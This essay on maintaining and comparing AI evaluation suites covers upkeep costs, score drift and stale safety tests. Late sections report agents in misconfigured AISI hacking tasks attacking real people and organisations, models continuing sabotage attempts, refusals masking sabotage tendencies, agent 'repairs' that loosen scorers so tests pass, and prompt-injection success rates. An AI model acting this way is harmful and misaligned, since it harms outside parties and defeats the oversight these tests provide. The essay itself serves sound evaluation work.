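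Outsiders can't see the traffic. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data, and predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. This is useful but well short of what a developer can do. The conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, so WildChat is going out of date, and somebody would have to collect new ones. In *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, a talk from July 2025, Wong favours tests that adapt to each model but warns that as models become safer and more capable, the tests that still reveal weaknesses will involve more dangerous material, which could shut academics out.

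Replay is weakest on rare, severe harms. OpenAI puts replay's limit at about one message in 200,000. If a disaster happened once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. Even then, replay would find the failure only if conversations with the old model could trigger it in the new one. Petri and Bloom can create extreme situations on purpose, but the failure rates they measure don't show how often such situations arise. A developer needs both methods, and OpenAI continues to use adversarial tests alongside replay.

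### Models that learn after release

All these methods depend on having a finished model to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen without one. Developers now train a model, fix its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), test it and release it. In the essay's example, a coding assistant instead adjusts its weights whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects its work. Some users object when it refuses a request, many with a legitimate reason. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that giving in usually pleases people. Six months later it may help with requests it refused during testing, though nobody attacked it or decided to change it.

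Such a system would undermine new tests for every model as much as fixed suites, because there would be no clear point at which it became a new model. The essay suggests limiting how far a system may drift before evaluators must test it again, keeping detailed logs of what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep the system safe. It does not fully develop any of these ideas, and it concedes that frontier models do not yet learn this way on a large scale.

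Generated tests would suit frequent retesting, since a full Petri run takes only hours. According to the essay, a system tested continuously might learn from the tests how to pass them. Evaluators could prevent this by testing a frozen copy and then deleting it, but the result would apply only to the system as it was when copied.

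## Whether waiting makes upkeep more expensive

Even a team that writes new tests for every model has to maintain the descriptions, simulated tools and judge models behind them, so every team has to decide how long to let faults accumulate. Waiting saves money if each round of maintenance is expensive even when it fixes little, but it wastes money if faults get harder to fix over time or do damage in the meantime.

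### A model of the maintenance interval

A simple model, invented for illustration and not fitted to any real suite, shows how these effects compete. Faults appear at a steady rate of *r* per week, and each does harm worth *h* hours of work for every week it remains. A round of maintenance costs *F* hours regardless of how many faults it fixes, plus *c* hours per fault. If the team holds a round every *T* weeks, *rT* faults build up in between, and each lasts *T*/2 weeks on average. The weekly cost is then

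*F*/*T* + *cr* + *hrT*/2.

The first term falls as the team waits longer, because it spreads the fixed cost over more weeks. The last term rises, because faults remain for longer. The total is lowest at

*T* = √(2*F*/(*hr*)).

With *F* = 40 hours, *r* = 2 and *h* = 1, the best interval is 6.3 weeks. Cutting *F* to 4 hours shortens it to 2 weeks. A tool that only reduced *c*, the repair time per fault, would save time but leave the best interval unchanged.

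A team doesn't need to find the best interval exactly. In the first example, the fixed time and the harm together come to 12.6 hours a week at the best interval, and 15.8 hours a week if the team waits half or twice as long. But with one round a year, they come to 53 hours a week.

In this model, the finding from the interface tests means that *c* rises with *T*. If every week of waiting adds *k* hours to each repair, the best interval becomes √(2*F*/(*r*(*h* + 2*k*))). The Saab cost model used 23 minutes for a repair made promptly and 110 minutes for one made after 60 weeks. If repair time rises linearly between those points, *k* is about a minute and a half per week, which shortens the best interval only from 6.3 weeks to 6.2. If faults did no harm while they remained, the best interval with the same *k* would be 29 weeks. At that value of *k*, the harm from wrong scores is a much stronger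 reason to make repairs often than the increase in repair time.

But two data points can't show whether repair time rises steadily. If it does, a repair after 30 weeks would take 66 minutes. If most of the increase comes in the first month, the repair would already take close to 110 minutes, and a team that had missed that month would lose little by waiting longer. If the increase comes late, the repair could still take close to 23 minutes. The Saab times are also per script, not per fault. A neglected script may contain four or five faults, in which case the time per fault may not have risen at all.

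Research on ordinary software also gives a reason to wait. *A Field Study of Scale Economies in Software Maintenance* (1997) examined enhancement projects at a large financial services company and estimated that combining small projects into larger planned releases could cut maintenance costs by 36%. In an earlier version of the work, Banker, Slaughter and colleagues found that the most productive project size was larger than 90% of the projects in the sample. These results suggest that *F* is high, but *c* could still rise over time. They leave out any harm to users who had to wait, because they compare the work put into each project with its output.

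### Checking that a changed suite still works

For AI suites, *F* includes the work of confirming that a changed evaluation still gives the right scores. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how this worked at Inspect Evals after eight months of maintenance. The library then held more than 70 evaluations, including capability suites and safety suites such as AgentHarm.

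Contributors run leading models on part of an evaluation and compare the scores with those from the reference implementation, normally the original authors' version. The results must agree within 5%, and somebody has to investigate any larger difference. Such differences are fairly common because authors often don't publish settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Contributors also have to repeat these tests by hand whenever an implementation changes, which Abbas and colleagues describe as a substantial overhead.

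Contributors test the whole dataset when they can. Otherwise they use a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the data. Small samples can cause false alarms. Suppose a model's true score on a large suite is 60% and a contributor tests it on 100 questions. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so even a perfect copy of the evaluation would give a score more than five points off almost a third of the time. Reducing that to one time in 20 would take about 370 questions. A tight limit on computing costs can therefore increase the time people spend investigating chance differences.

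Inspect Evals' later instructions, in *AGENTS.md*, set a smaller budget for the report on a new or heavily revised evaluation. Contributors run the full dataset or spend $5 per model, whichever costs less, and normally test three models. If $5 buys fewer than 20 samples, they can ask the maintainers for more resources. With 20 samples and a true score of 60%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so a run of that size can't confirm that a repair left the scores unchanged, though it can expose a scorer that rejects every answer.

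A suite's design can also reduce the work in each round of upkeep. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) presents KNOWS, a capability suite for web agents. The team tried to choose tasks that don't depend on the date or on a single website. That left 23 web addresses and the stored answers to 20 tasks to check regularly. The team checks them by hand, and will switch to automatic checks once those prove consistently accurate. If each manual check took five minutes, all 43 would take less than four hours.

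### Running the models again

If a repair changes the instructions or the environment, the team has to rerun the models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports 156 new runs on Terminal-Bench tasks for about $115. Among four leading agents with known prices, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. At those prices, running one agent once on all 89 tasks in version 2.0 would cost about $40 to $220, and retesting 19 agents, the number Buchanan and colleagues compared, roughly $750 to $4,200. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a few very long runs can pull the average above the median and a leaderboard needs several attempts at each task.

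If an hour of staff time costs $100, a $4,200 rerun is equivalent to 42 hours of work, close to the higher value of *F* in the model. Other suites cost much more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and one through SWE-bench Multimodal at over $2,200 for the most expensive model it lists. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures for many capability suites, including these:

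| Capability suite | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | $8–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven research engineering tasks | $140–$840 |
| MLE-bench | One attempt at 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Retesting five models on PaperBench would cost $47,500, equivalent to 475 hours of staff time. With *r* = 2 and *h* = 1 as before, the best interval would be about 22 weeks. A suite that is expensive to retest therefore justifies longer waits, even if its faults are as common and harmful as those of a cheaper suite.

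Repeated runs multiply these costs. One project spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine suites once, and running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats are especially useful in safety work because an agent that behaves well once may not do so every time. On one customer-service suite, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed eight times in a row.

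Rescoring saved output can cost much less than a rerun. Of the PaperBench total, about $8,000 pays for the agent's work and $1,320 pays for a judge model to grade it. With a more expensive judge, grading would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the agent's work. Teams that maintain safety suites with judge models can therefore afford to correct their scorers often only if the judge is cheap.

Testing fewer tasks also saves money. According to Hugging Face, researchers have reduced suites of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 with little effect on model rankings. For agent suites, the best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by using only tasks that agents had passed 30–70% of the time. Selecting tasks this way would be risky for a safety suite meant to catch regressions, because it leaves out the tasks that every model currently passes.

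Longer runs may push costs up further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results in March 2026 suggesting that tests with modest limits on computing power underestimate what models can do on hacking tasks. It has since run models with large computing budgets on tasks in several other fields, including software engineering and healthcare. A team that stops its agents early to save money could wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

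### Human baselines, labels and attacks

Paying people to attempt a task can cost far more than running a model on it. RE-Bench's human baseline consists of 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours. At $100 an hour, the maximum of 568 hours would cost $56,800, compared with at most $840 for one pass by a model. If a repair changes how hard a task is, the task's old human baseline no longer applies. A team that expects to change the same task twice should make both changes before paying anyone to attempt it again.

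Human labels are easier to reuse. The comparison of OS-Harm's judge with a verifier used 147 runs that people had classified as harmful or harmless. At ten minutes per run, classifying them would take about 25 hours. If the team keeps the runs and labels, it can test the next judge model on them for little more than the cost of running the judge. It needs new labels when agents start behaving in ways the old runs don't include.

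Developers seldom publish what they pay specialist red-teamers, so it is hard to give a typical price for new attacks. Specialists need time to learn how a system works, which favours hiring them for a large job. But published attacks soon lose value, so a team that buys a year's worth could release them in stages and hold some back until the next model arrives.

### Costs that grow with delay

One fault in neglected software can lead to others. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) presents a capability suite in which models repair code that has failed its project's automatic checks. Its maintainers periodically confirm that each task still works, and replace any unavailable software package with the nearest working version. The new version may cause further failures, which the maintainers then fix in the reference solution. This is one way *c* could rise with *T*, though the example doesn't show how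 fast.

Other costs rise suddenly when a developer withdraws a model. Announced shutdown dates are therefore more useful for planning than a regular interval. A team that plans to change its suite in February should consider doing so in December if an important comparison model will be shut down in January.

The harm from a fault also varies far more than the model assumes. Buchanan and colleagues found that five of the 28 repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates. One of these tasks required agents to write a program that worked in two programming languages. The original scorer failed any solution that left extra files in the folder, a rule the instructions didn't mention. After the repair, the average pass rate on this task rose from 5% to 80%. Fixing those five tasks immediately and leaving the other 23 for the next round would have removed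 most of the distortion.

Agents had passed four of these five tasks at most 5% of the time, so a very low pass rate is a useful warning sign. The equivalent in a safety suite might be a task that every model passes. A scorer that misses harm does little damage until somebody uses the result, so checks are more useful just before a release decision than just after it.

| Cost | When it arises | What it favours |
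|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a changed suite works | Every round | Batches |
| Rerunning models | Every change to instructions or environment | Batches |
| New human baselines | Every change to a task's difficulty | Batches, if the same task would otherwise change twice |
| Tracing linked software failures | More often after long neglect | Frequent repair |
| Wrong scores in use | Until somebody corrects them | Frequent repair, especially before a release decision |
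| Loss of older models | When a developer withdraws them | Repair before the shutdown date |

### Audits and repairs by AI agents

AI agents have made looking for faults much cheaper. The audit by Wang and colleagues cost about $0.60 per task, so a suite of 500 tasks would cost $200 to $400. The agent also suggests a fix for each fault. When the researchers checked 56 of the major faults it had reported from reading the tasks alone, 73% were clearly real. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent could also read records of earlier runs, 92% of 25 reported faults were real.

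In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five models to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks in under 12 minutes for less than $15. Together, the models found 20 of the 24 faults that experts had independently identified, while the best single model found 13. But the models produced 383 findings in total, many of them duplicates or minor concerns. The researchers sorted the 272 that didn't match the experts' list in less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each, which is enough time to discard obvious mistakes but not to investigate a doubtful scorer.

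Buchanan and colleagues had agents draft repairs to Terminal-Bench. One agent gathers the task files, records of earlier runs and users' complaints. A second looks for faults and proposes a fix, and a third challenges the diagnosis and runs the reference solution. The agents get at most five attempts at a repair and can't change the suite themselves, so a maintainer has to approve every fix.

The agents flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired (57.1% precision and 71.4% recall). The agents had helped to identify those 28 tasks, so this was not an independent test. A better test used 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, another capability suite, whose team reviewed every task by hand. The agents flagged 14, and the team confirmed 12. The agents missed a wrong reference answer, a scorer that gave inconsistent results, an ambiguous question and two errors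 in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks.

The agents were least consistent at recognising tasks that had broken because outside software or websites had changed. Rerunning the reference solution caught all of these cases in Terminal-Bench, without any judgement by a model. A team could run that check every night and use the more expensive audit every few weeks.

Inspect Evals also uses agents for repairs. A contributor gives the agent a link to a failed test, and the agent finds the cause, tries a fix, checks it and submits the change. An agent reviewing a whole evaluation against the library's standards must not change anything it has little confidence about, and must record its doubts. According to the *Evaluation Checklist*, a human maintainer still reviews each new evaluation. In *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, Inspect Evals asks users to upload the records of runs that went wrong, which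 can make diagnosis easier.

These tools could bring *F* close to the lower value in the model. At Wang and colleagues' prices, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 costs $57. A $15 validation run and three hours of staff time bring the total to less than $400, equivalent to four hours of work. Cheaper audits don't reduce the cost of rerunning the leaderboard, though. A team could therefore audit the suite every two weeks, correct scorers when it can reuse saved output, and leave changes that require reruns until a later release.

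Removing the human reviewer would lower *F* further, but at considerable risk. Some of the proposed Terminal-Bench repairs only hid the symptom, for example by making the scorer accept more answers. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* describes the same problem in interface tests, where an agent with no independent standard of correctness can't reliably tell whether it has repaired a test or only made it pass. In a safety suite, a loosened scorer could pass harmful behaviour, though scripted harmful runs would catch some of these errors.

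The error rates may also differ for safety suites. Wang and colleagues manually checked only capability suites, and Tu and colleagues did not test their method on web, operating-system or interactive tool-use suites, the types most similar to simulated offices. Wang and colleagues' agent reported major faults at very different rates across safety suites, in 8 of the 110 OS-Harm tasks it examined but 176 of 200 from SeCodePLT, a suite about code security. Before relying on automatic audits, a safety team should check by hand a sample of the tasks the agent flagged, to see how much time false alarms would waste, and a sample of those it didn't, to see how many faults it misses.

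## Whether scores stay comparable as a suite changes

When audits and repairs take little work, a team can change its suite every few weeks, but each change can move the scores. This hardly mattered for the interface tests at Saab, because an interface test passes or fails on today's build, and once the developers have dealt with a failure, nobody needs to compare the result with last year's. Safety scores stay in use much longer. Developers compare them with the scores of rival models and of their own earlier models, and a regulator may compare them with a threshold set two years earlier. If the suite has changed in the meantime, a difference between two scores may come from the models, the suite or both.

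Epoch AI considers comparisons of OSWorld scores over time uncertain because the July 2025 overhaul changed most of the suite's scoring scripts as well as its instructions, and further edits followed. Correcting an error that made a task needlessly hard raises scores, so later models seem to have improved more than they have. Epoch AI commends the effort to fix errors but calls continual editing highly atypical for a suite that isn't meant to be live.

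Tasks that use live websites can change even when nobody edits them. Scores also depend on which tools the harness gives the agent. About 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only typed commands, and in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. On the official leaderboard, agents that can run code score considerably higher than those that only use the screen. Two OSWorld scores from different years may therefore reflect different instructions, scorers, websites and tools as well as different models.

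### How drift can go unnoticed

Suppose a safety suite has 200 tasks, and a model behaves safely in half of them. Each month the maintainers replace 10 of the original tasks with new ones on which the same model scores 20 points lower. Those 10 tasks make up 5% of the suite, so the model's score falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point a month. After a year the maintainers have replaced 120 tasks, and the model scores 38% although it has not changed.

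With 200 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 points. A one-point fall is well within that error, so no single month looks wrong. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 5 points, so even the full year's fall of 12 points is only about 2.4 standard errors.

In practice the drift would be harder to see, because most of the monthly scores would be for new models. If those models became safer by one point a month, the published scores would stay flat. It would be more dangerous if the new tasks were instead 20 points easier than the old ones, because a year without improvement would then look like 12 points of progress.

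A team can catch drift sooner by running one model on every version of the suite and fitting a line through the scores. If the errors are independent, the slope in this example should reach about twice its standard error after eight months, when the difference between the first and last scores would still look like chance.

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of young people since 1969, shows the same effect in real data. Grissmer, Beaton and Hedges, in *An Agenda for NAEP Validity Research*, estimated that national mathematics scores rose by 0.28 to 0.64 percentile points a year between 1973 and 1999, depending on age. The standard error of a single score was larger, at 0.8 to 1.3 points. Across nine groups of pupils, none of the score differences between 1996 and 1999 was statistically significant, but all nine differences between 1982 and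 1999 were.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP also provides the best-documented case of small changes to a test distorting a trend. In 1986, the estimated reading ability of 17-year-olds had fallen so steeply since 1984 that the officials in charge did not believe it. Nine-year-olds also did worse, while 13-year-olds did slightly better. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reports that the officials asked test publishers and state education offices whether other tests had shown a similar decline. None had, so the officials held back NAEP's report on reading trends.

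The cause was hard to find. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected NAEP's changes to the assessment, but could not estimate their effect from the existing data. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a government panel noted that the 1986 test had taken place 22 days earlier in the year and had asked pupils more background questions. The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and that schools had caused it by teaching less phonics. It was difficult to prove her wrong because no pupils had taken both kinds of test under the same conditions.

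NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and 1986 tests in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They concluded, as Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The large apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Haertel, who had chaired the government panel, explains in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016) that questions had moved within the test booklets and that neighbouring questions can affect one another. The 1990 analysis still described the results as not fully understood, and NAEP never reported the 1986 scores.

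AI suites normally run each task in a separate session, so task order matters less. But the instructions and tools that surround every task can have a similar effect, as the warning about disabled authentication did in ClawsBench. A maintainer who adds such a warning might list it as a minor change to the harness. NAEP's officials noticed their problem only because the drop was too large to believe. If it had been a third of the size, they might well have published it as a finding about American schools.

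Beaton drew the lesson "When measuring change, do not change the measure", but added that nobody could follow it exactly. NAEP came close in the 1990s, when it reused the same forms of its long-term trend test for years. Haertel thinks this may have made the test worse at measuring change, because the questions became so dated. By 2004 the science questions were so out of date that NAEP suspended that part of the test. A safety team that never changes its suite may likewise end up with comparable scores for a threat that no longer matters. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, reports that NAEP responded more practically by becoming much more cautious about changes that seem insubstantial. Its next contract required extensive field tests of any new design.

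### Version numbers and bridging runs

Every published score needs a full version label, because a new name alone may not be enough. XLANG Lab called its repaired suite OSWorld-Verified, but people kept calling it OSWorld. *OSWorld 2.0* is easier to tell apart, and Epoch AI lists it as a separate suite. But a score on it can be either the share of tasks an agent completes in full or the average share of checkpoints it passes, so the label must also state the measure.

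Different version numbers indicate that two scores may not be comparable. To measure how much the change itself moved the scores, a team needs to do a bridging run, testing the same model on both the old and new versions. Suppose a team repairs some tasks in a 200-task suite, and a model passes 96 tasks on both versions, 14 only on the new one and 4 only on the old one. Its score then rises from 50% to 55%.

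If the team treats the two runs as unrelated, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points and the rise could easily be chance. But 182 tasks gave the same result both times and so contribute nothing to the difference. If the model passes *b* tasks only on the new version and *c* only on the old, out of *n* in total, the standard error of the paired difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

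The standard error of the paired difference is 2.1 points, so the rise is about 2.4 standard errors and probably real. The paired comparison is more than twice as precise as an unpaired one and needs no extra runs. It works for repairs, where each new task has an old counterpart. Agents can also behave differently from one run to the next, so the team should repeat the runs if it has the resources.

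Testing one model on both the old and new suites is rarely enough to make scores comparable, because a change can affect strong and weak models differently. In 2004, NAEP, the US school assessment, tested pupils under its old and new procedures in parallel. The average reading score of nine-year-olds was 219 under the old procedures and 216 under the new ones. But the gap was one point at the 90th percentile and seven at the 10th, because the new procedures included more pupils with disabilities. Adding three points to every later score would have overcorrected at the 90th percentile and undercorrected at the 10th. NAEP instead published both sets of results for 2004 and started a new trend line. Similarly, METR's revision of its time-horizon suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 and lowered the one for GPT-4.

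### Anchor tasks

A team can also link two versions through anchor tasks kept unchanged in both. This allows a rough comparison even between models that were never tested on the same version. Kolen writes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the common questions must represent the content of the whole test and appear in the same context each time. In a safety suite, the anchors would need the same mixture of malicious requests, planted instructions and accidental hazards as the other tasks.

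Suppose two versions of a suite share 40 anchor tasks. Model A takes the old version and passes 20 anchors and 50% of the whole suite. Model B takes the new version and passes 24 anchors but only 46% of the whole suite. The anchor results suggest that B is 10 points better and that the other new tasks are harder. But if the results are independent, the standard error of a 10-point difference on 40 tasks is about 11 points. Pairing the results task by task would reduce the error, though probably not enough to settle whether B is better. In the 1980s NAEP linked its reading tests for 17-year-olds with between 53 and 87 common questions, and it had large samples of pupils. An AI team with few models to test needs more anchors.

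A task can become easier or harder even if its wording stays the same. Kolen cites a question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because the news had covered the subject rather than because pupils knew more science. NAEP therefore checks whether each old question still works as before. In 1994, it found that three of the 195 questions in its long-term reading test no longer did, and treated them as new. An AI team could similarly look for anchor tasks on which scores have risen much faster than on the others.

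### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together. A hard task then counts as hard whoever happened to attempt it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar idea to whole capability suites. They assume that the score of model *m* on suite *b* is

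score = σ(α*_b_*(C*_m_* − D*_b_*)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the suite's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the suite's difficulty scores 50%.

The calculation can treat two versions of a suite as separate suites. Suppose α is 1 for both, and a model with a capability of 2 scores 50% on the old version and 27% on the new one. The old version then has a difficulty of 2, and the new one has a difficulty of 3. A later model that scores 50% on the new version has a capability of 3, so its expected score on the old version is 73%, even if it was never tested on it.

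The calculation needs models that were tested on several suites, because only their results connect one suite to another. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three suites or fewer and used the remaining 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 suites. They set the difficulty of one suite, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, because the data determine only relative positions. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with a different scale. On that scale, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

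Other projects fix the scale in different ways. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a capability suite for computer science research, includes the model Kimi K2.7 only to define zero on its index. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a capability scale to adjust AI prices for quality. It first fits a set of anchor suites and then holds them fixed, so that recent suites with few results can't distort the link between older and newer models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats METR's time horizon as another use of item response theory. The time horizon is easier to interpret than Epoch AI's index, but the index can combine more kinds of suite.

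Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capability, though they acknowledge that this is not strictly true. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on the programming suite SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A single number would probably describe safety even less well, since a model may refuse malicious requests but still obey instructions planted in a web page. Separate scales for different kinds of harm would avoid some of this problem, but each scale would need enough results of its own.

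Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest suites, on which few models do well yet. Item response theory still requires version labels, because entering scores from before and after an overhaul under one name would assign a single difficulty to two different tests.

### How linking errors add up

Each link between two versions has its own error. If a team changes its suite every month and each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, the combined error of the 12 links after a year is √12, or about 3.5 points. A team that changes its suite once a year, with equally precise links, has an error of 1 point. After five years, the error is about 7.7 points with monthly changes and 2.2 points with yearly ones. Haertel describes the same accumulation in NAEP, where small errors arise between one assessment and the next even when the procedures stay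 the same.

This is a drawback of frequent changes, but the comparison assumes that a year's changes are as easy to measure as a month's. In the drift example, a team could measure each month's swaps by running a model once on the 10 outgoing and 10 incoming tasks, and the standard error of the change in the total score would be up to 1.1 points. If the team waited a year and measured all 120 swaps together, again with one run per task, the error would be up to 3.7 points, the same as for the 12 monthly links combined. The yearly link is more precise for the same effort only when its error depends on something other than the number of changed tasks, such as the size of the anchor set.

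A team can also stop errors from accumulating by comparing every new version directly with one stored base version. If each comparison has an error of 1 point, the error between the latest version and the base stays at 1 point, however many versions came between. This works only while the base version still runs.

Errors in the same direction add up faster than random ones. If every monthly link makes the new tasks seem half a point harder than they are, the corrected scores will be 6 points too high after a year. Random errors of the same size would add up to about 1.7 points.

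### Withdrawn models and leaked anchors

A bridging run needs a model that is still available, and most outsiders will soon be unable to run GPT-5. They can instead link the two versions by running current models on the old one, much as NAEP gave its 1984 test to pupils in 1988. But this doesn't work if the old version no longer runs or if current models all score close to its ceiling.

Models with downloadable weights make good permanent references because anyone with a copy can keep running them. But they become less useful as suites get harder. In the equation above, a small change in difficulty moves a score of 5% about a fifth as much as a score of 50%. A team therefore needs references at several levels of ability and has to add stronger ones over time.

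Anchors fail in a more misleading way when they leak into training data. Suppose a new model is no safer than its predecessor, which scored 50% on both the anchors and the new tasks of its time. Training on the leaked anchors raises the new model's score on them to 70%, but it still scores 50% on tasks it hasn't seen. If the team tests it on a fresh set of tasks and relies on the anchors for comparison, it will conclude that the model has improved and that the fresh tasks are harder than the last set. Correcting for this supposed difficulty would raise the new model's score and make it look safer than its predecessor. A second set of anchors that the team never publishes would reveal the problem, because scores on the two sets would diverge.

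Some changes are too large for any of these methods to make the scores interchangeable. Kolen distinguishes equating, which requires two tests to measure the same thing in the same way, from weaker kinds of linking that rest on strong assumptions. A repaired suite may meet the requirement for equating, but a suite overhauled to replace two-minute tasks with tasks lasting hours can't. One of the designs Kolen considers would run the old and new tests side by side for a while, so that the trend can continue even if the first attempt to link them fails. Both tests would then have to be maintained. NAEP has kept a separate long-term trend test since the 1980s, but twice postponed the round planned for 2016, mainly for budgetary reasons.

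When scores from different versions of a suite can't be reliably linked, people can still compare models tested on the same version. This is also the easiest approach when a developer writes new tests for each model. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same replayed coding tasks as GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison did not depend on any earlier suite. The comparison could show whether Astra misbehaved less often than Sol, but not whether either model met a standard set on an older test.

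## Whether anyone can tell that a safety test has gone stale

Every maintenance schedule depends on someone noticing that a test no longer works. Owners of interface tests usually find out quickly, because a script that can't find a button stops with an error, but a stale safety test often keeps running and reports a pass.

Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah (2018), in *Visual Web Test Repair*, ran the tests of four web applications on successive releases and recorded 733 breakages. In about 98% of them, the test stopped at the step that needed repair. In the rest, it stopped at a later step, and a tester had to work back to the cause.

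The researchers never observed a silent breakage, in which a test runs to the end but no longer does what its author intended. Their address-book example shows how one could happen. After an update rearranges a form, the test types a company's name into the "Nickname" field. If no later step depends on that field, the test still passes. Only someone watching the screen would notice, so they may have missed a few silent breakages.

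*ReproBreak* (2026), a newer dataset of the same kind of fault, treats a passing test as evidence that nothing broke. That rule works well enough for web pages but would be unsafe for a safety suite. In the simulated office's confidential-document task, an agent may pass because it is careful. It may also pass because its developer trained it on that very request, because the request imitates a trick that attackers have abandoned, or because the agent has realised that the office is a mock-up. Pass rates don't distinguish between these cases, yet Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety suites they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on them.

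Obsolete tests can stay in use for years. According to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), security researchers used network intrusion datasets from the 1990s for over a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years.

### When a dangerous ability looks absent

Tests of dangerous abilities can fail silently in the opposite way, because a low score is reassuring and a broken tool lowers the score. For example, if the target computer in a hacking test rejects every connection, the model fails and looks harmless.

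In July 2026, AISI ran hacking tasks that it had set up incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, Cyber Daily reported. The runs continued, and some of the agents attacked real people and organisations in search of another way in. Anyone who looked only at the number of solved tasks would have seen models failing. AISI discovered the problem because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

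A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the ability in question. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before those systems. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Refusals can hide a bad tendency in the same way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage, but the models it tested often refused the task, which left them no opportunity to sabotage it. In a later round, AISI found almost no refusals from Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI also tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way, Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

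### Attacks that developers already know

A fixed collection of attacks becomes a weaker test once developers train against it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with fresh ones on agents that encounter hostile instructions planted in the material they read. For each defence, the researchers used the most successful attack of each kind. On one small open-weight model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the fresh ones 41.8%. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that looked strong against the fixed attacks let through as many as half of the fresh ones, so a developer who relied on the fixed collection could have chosen a poor defence.

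Leading commercial models show a similar pattern. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one family of fixed attacks almost never worked on either model. The most successful fresh attacks worked in 5–9% of attempts on those two models and Claude Fable 5.1.

Neither study shows directly that attacks become less effective with age. Both compared fixed and fresh attacks at a single point in time, and the fixed ones may have been weaker from the start. To measure ageing, a team would have to try both kinds on successive models. Suppose the fixed attacks succeed 30% of the time on one model and 5% on the next, while fresh attacks succeed 40% and 38% of the time. The fixed attacks alone would suggest a sixfold improvement, but the new model is hardly safer against anyone who can write a new attack.

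Fresh attackers are not a constant standard either, because they improve with practice and better tools. A steady success rate could mean that models and attackers have improved at the same pace. The team should record how much time and computing power the attackers had, and have the same attackers test the old model if it is still available.

### Judges that misread new answers

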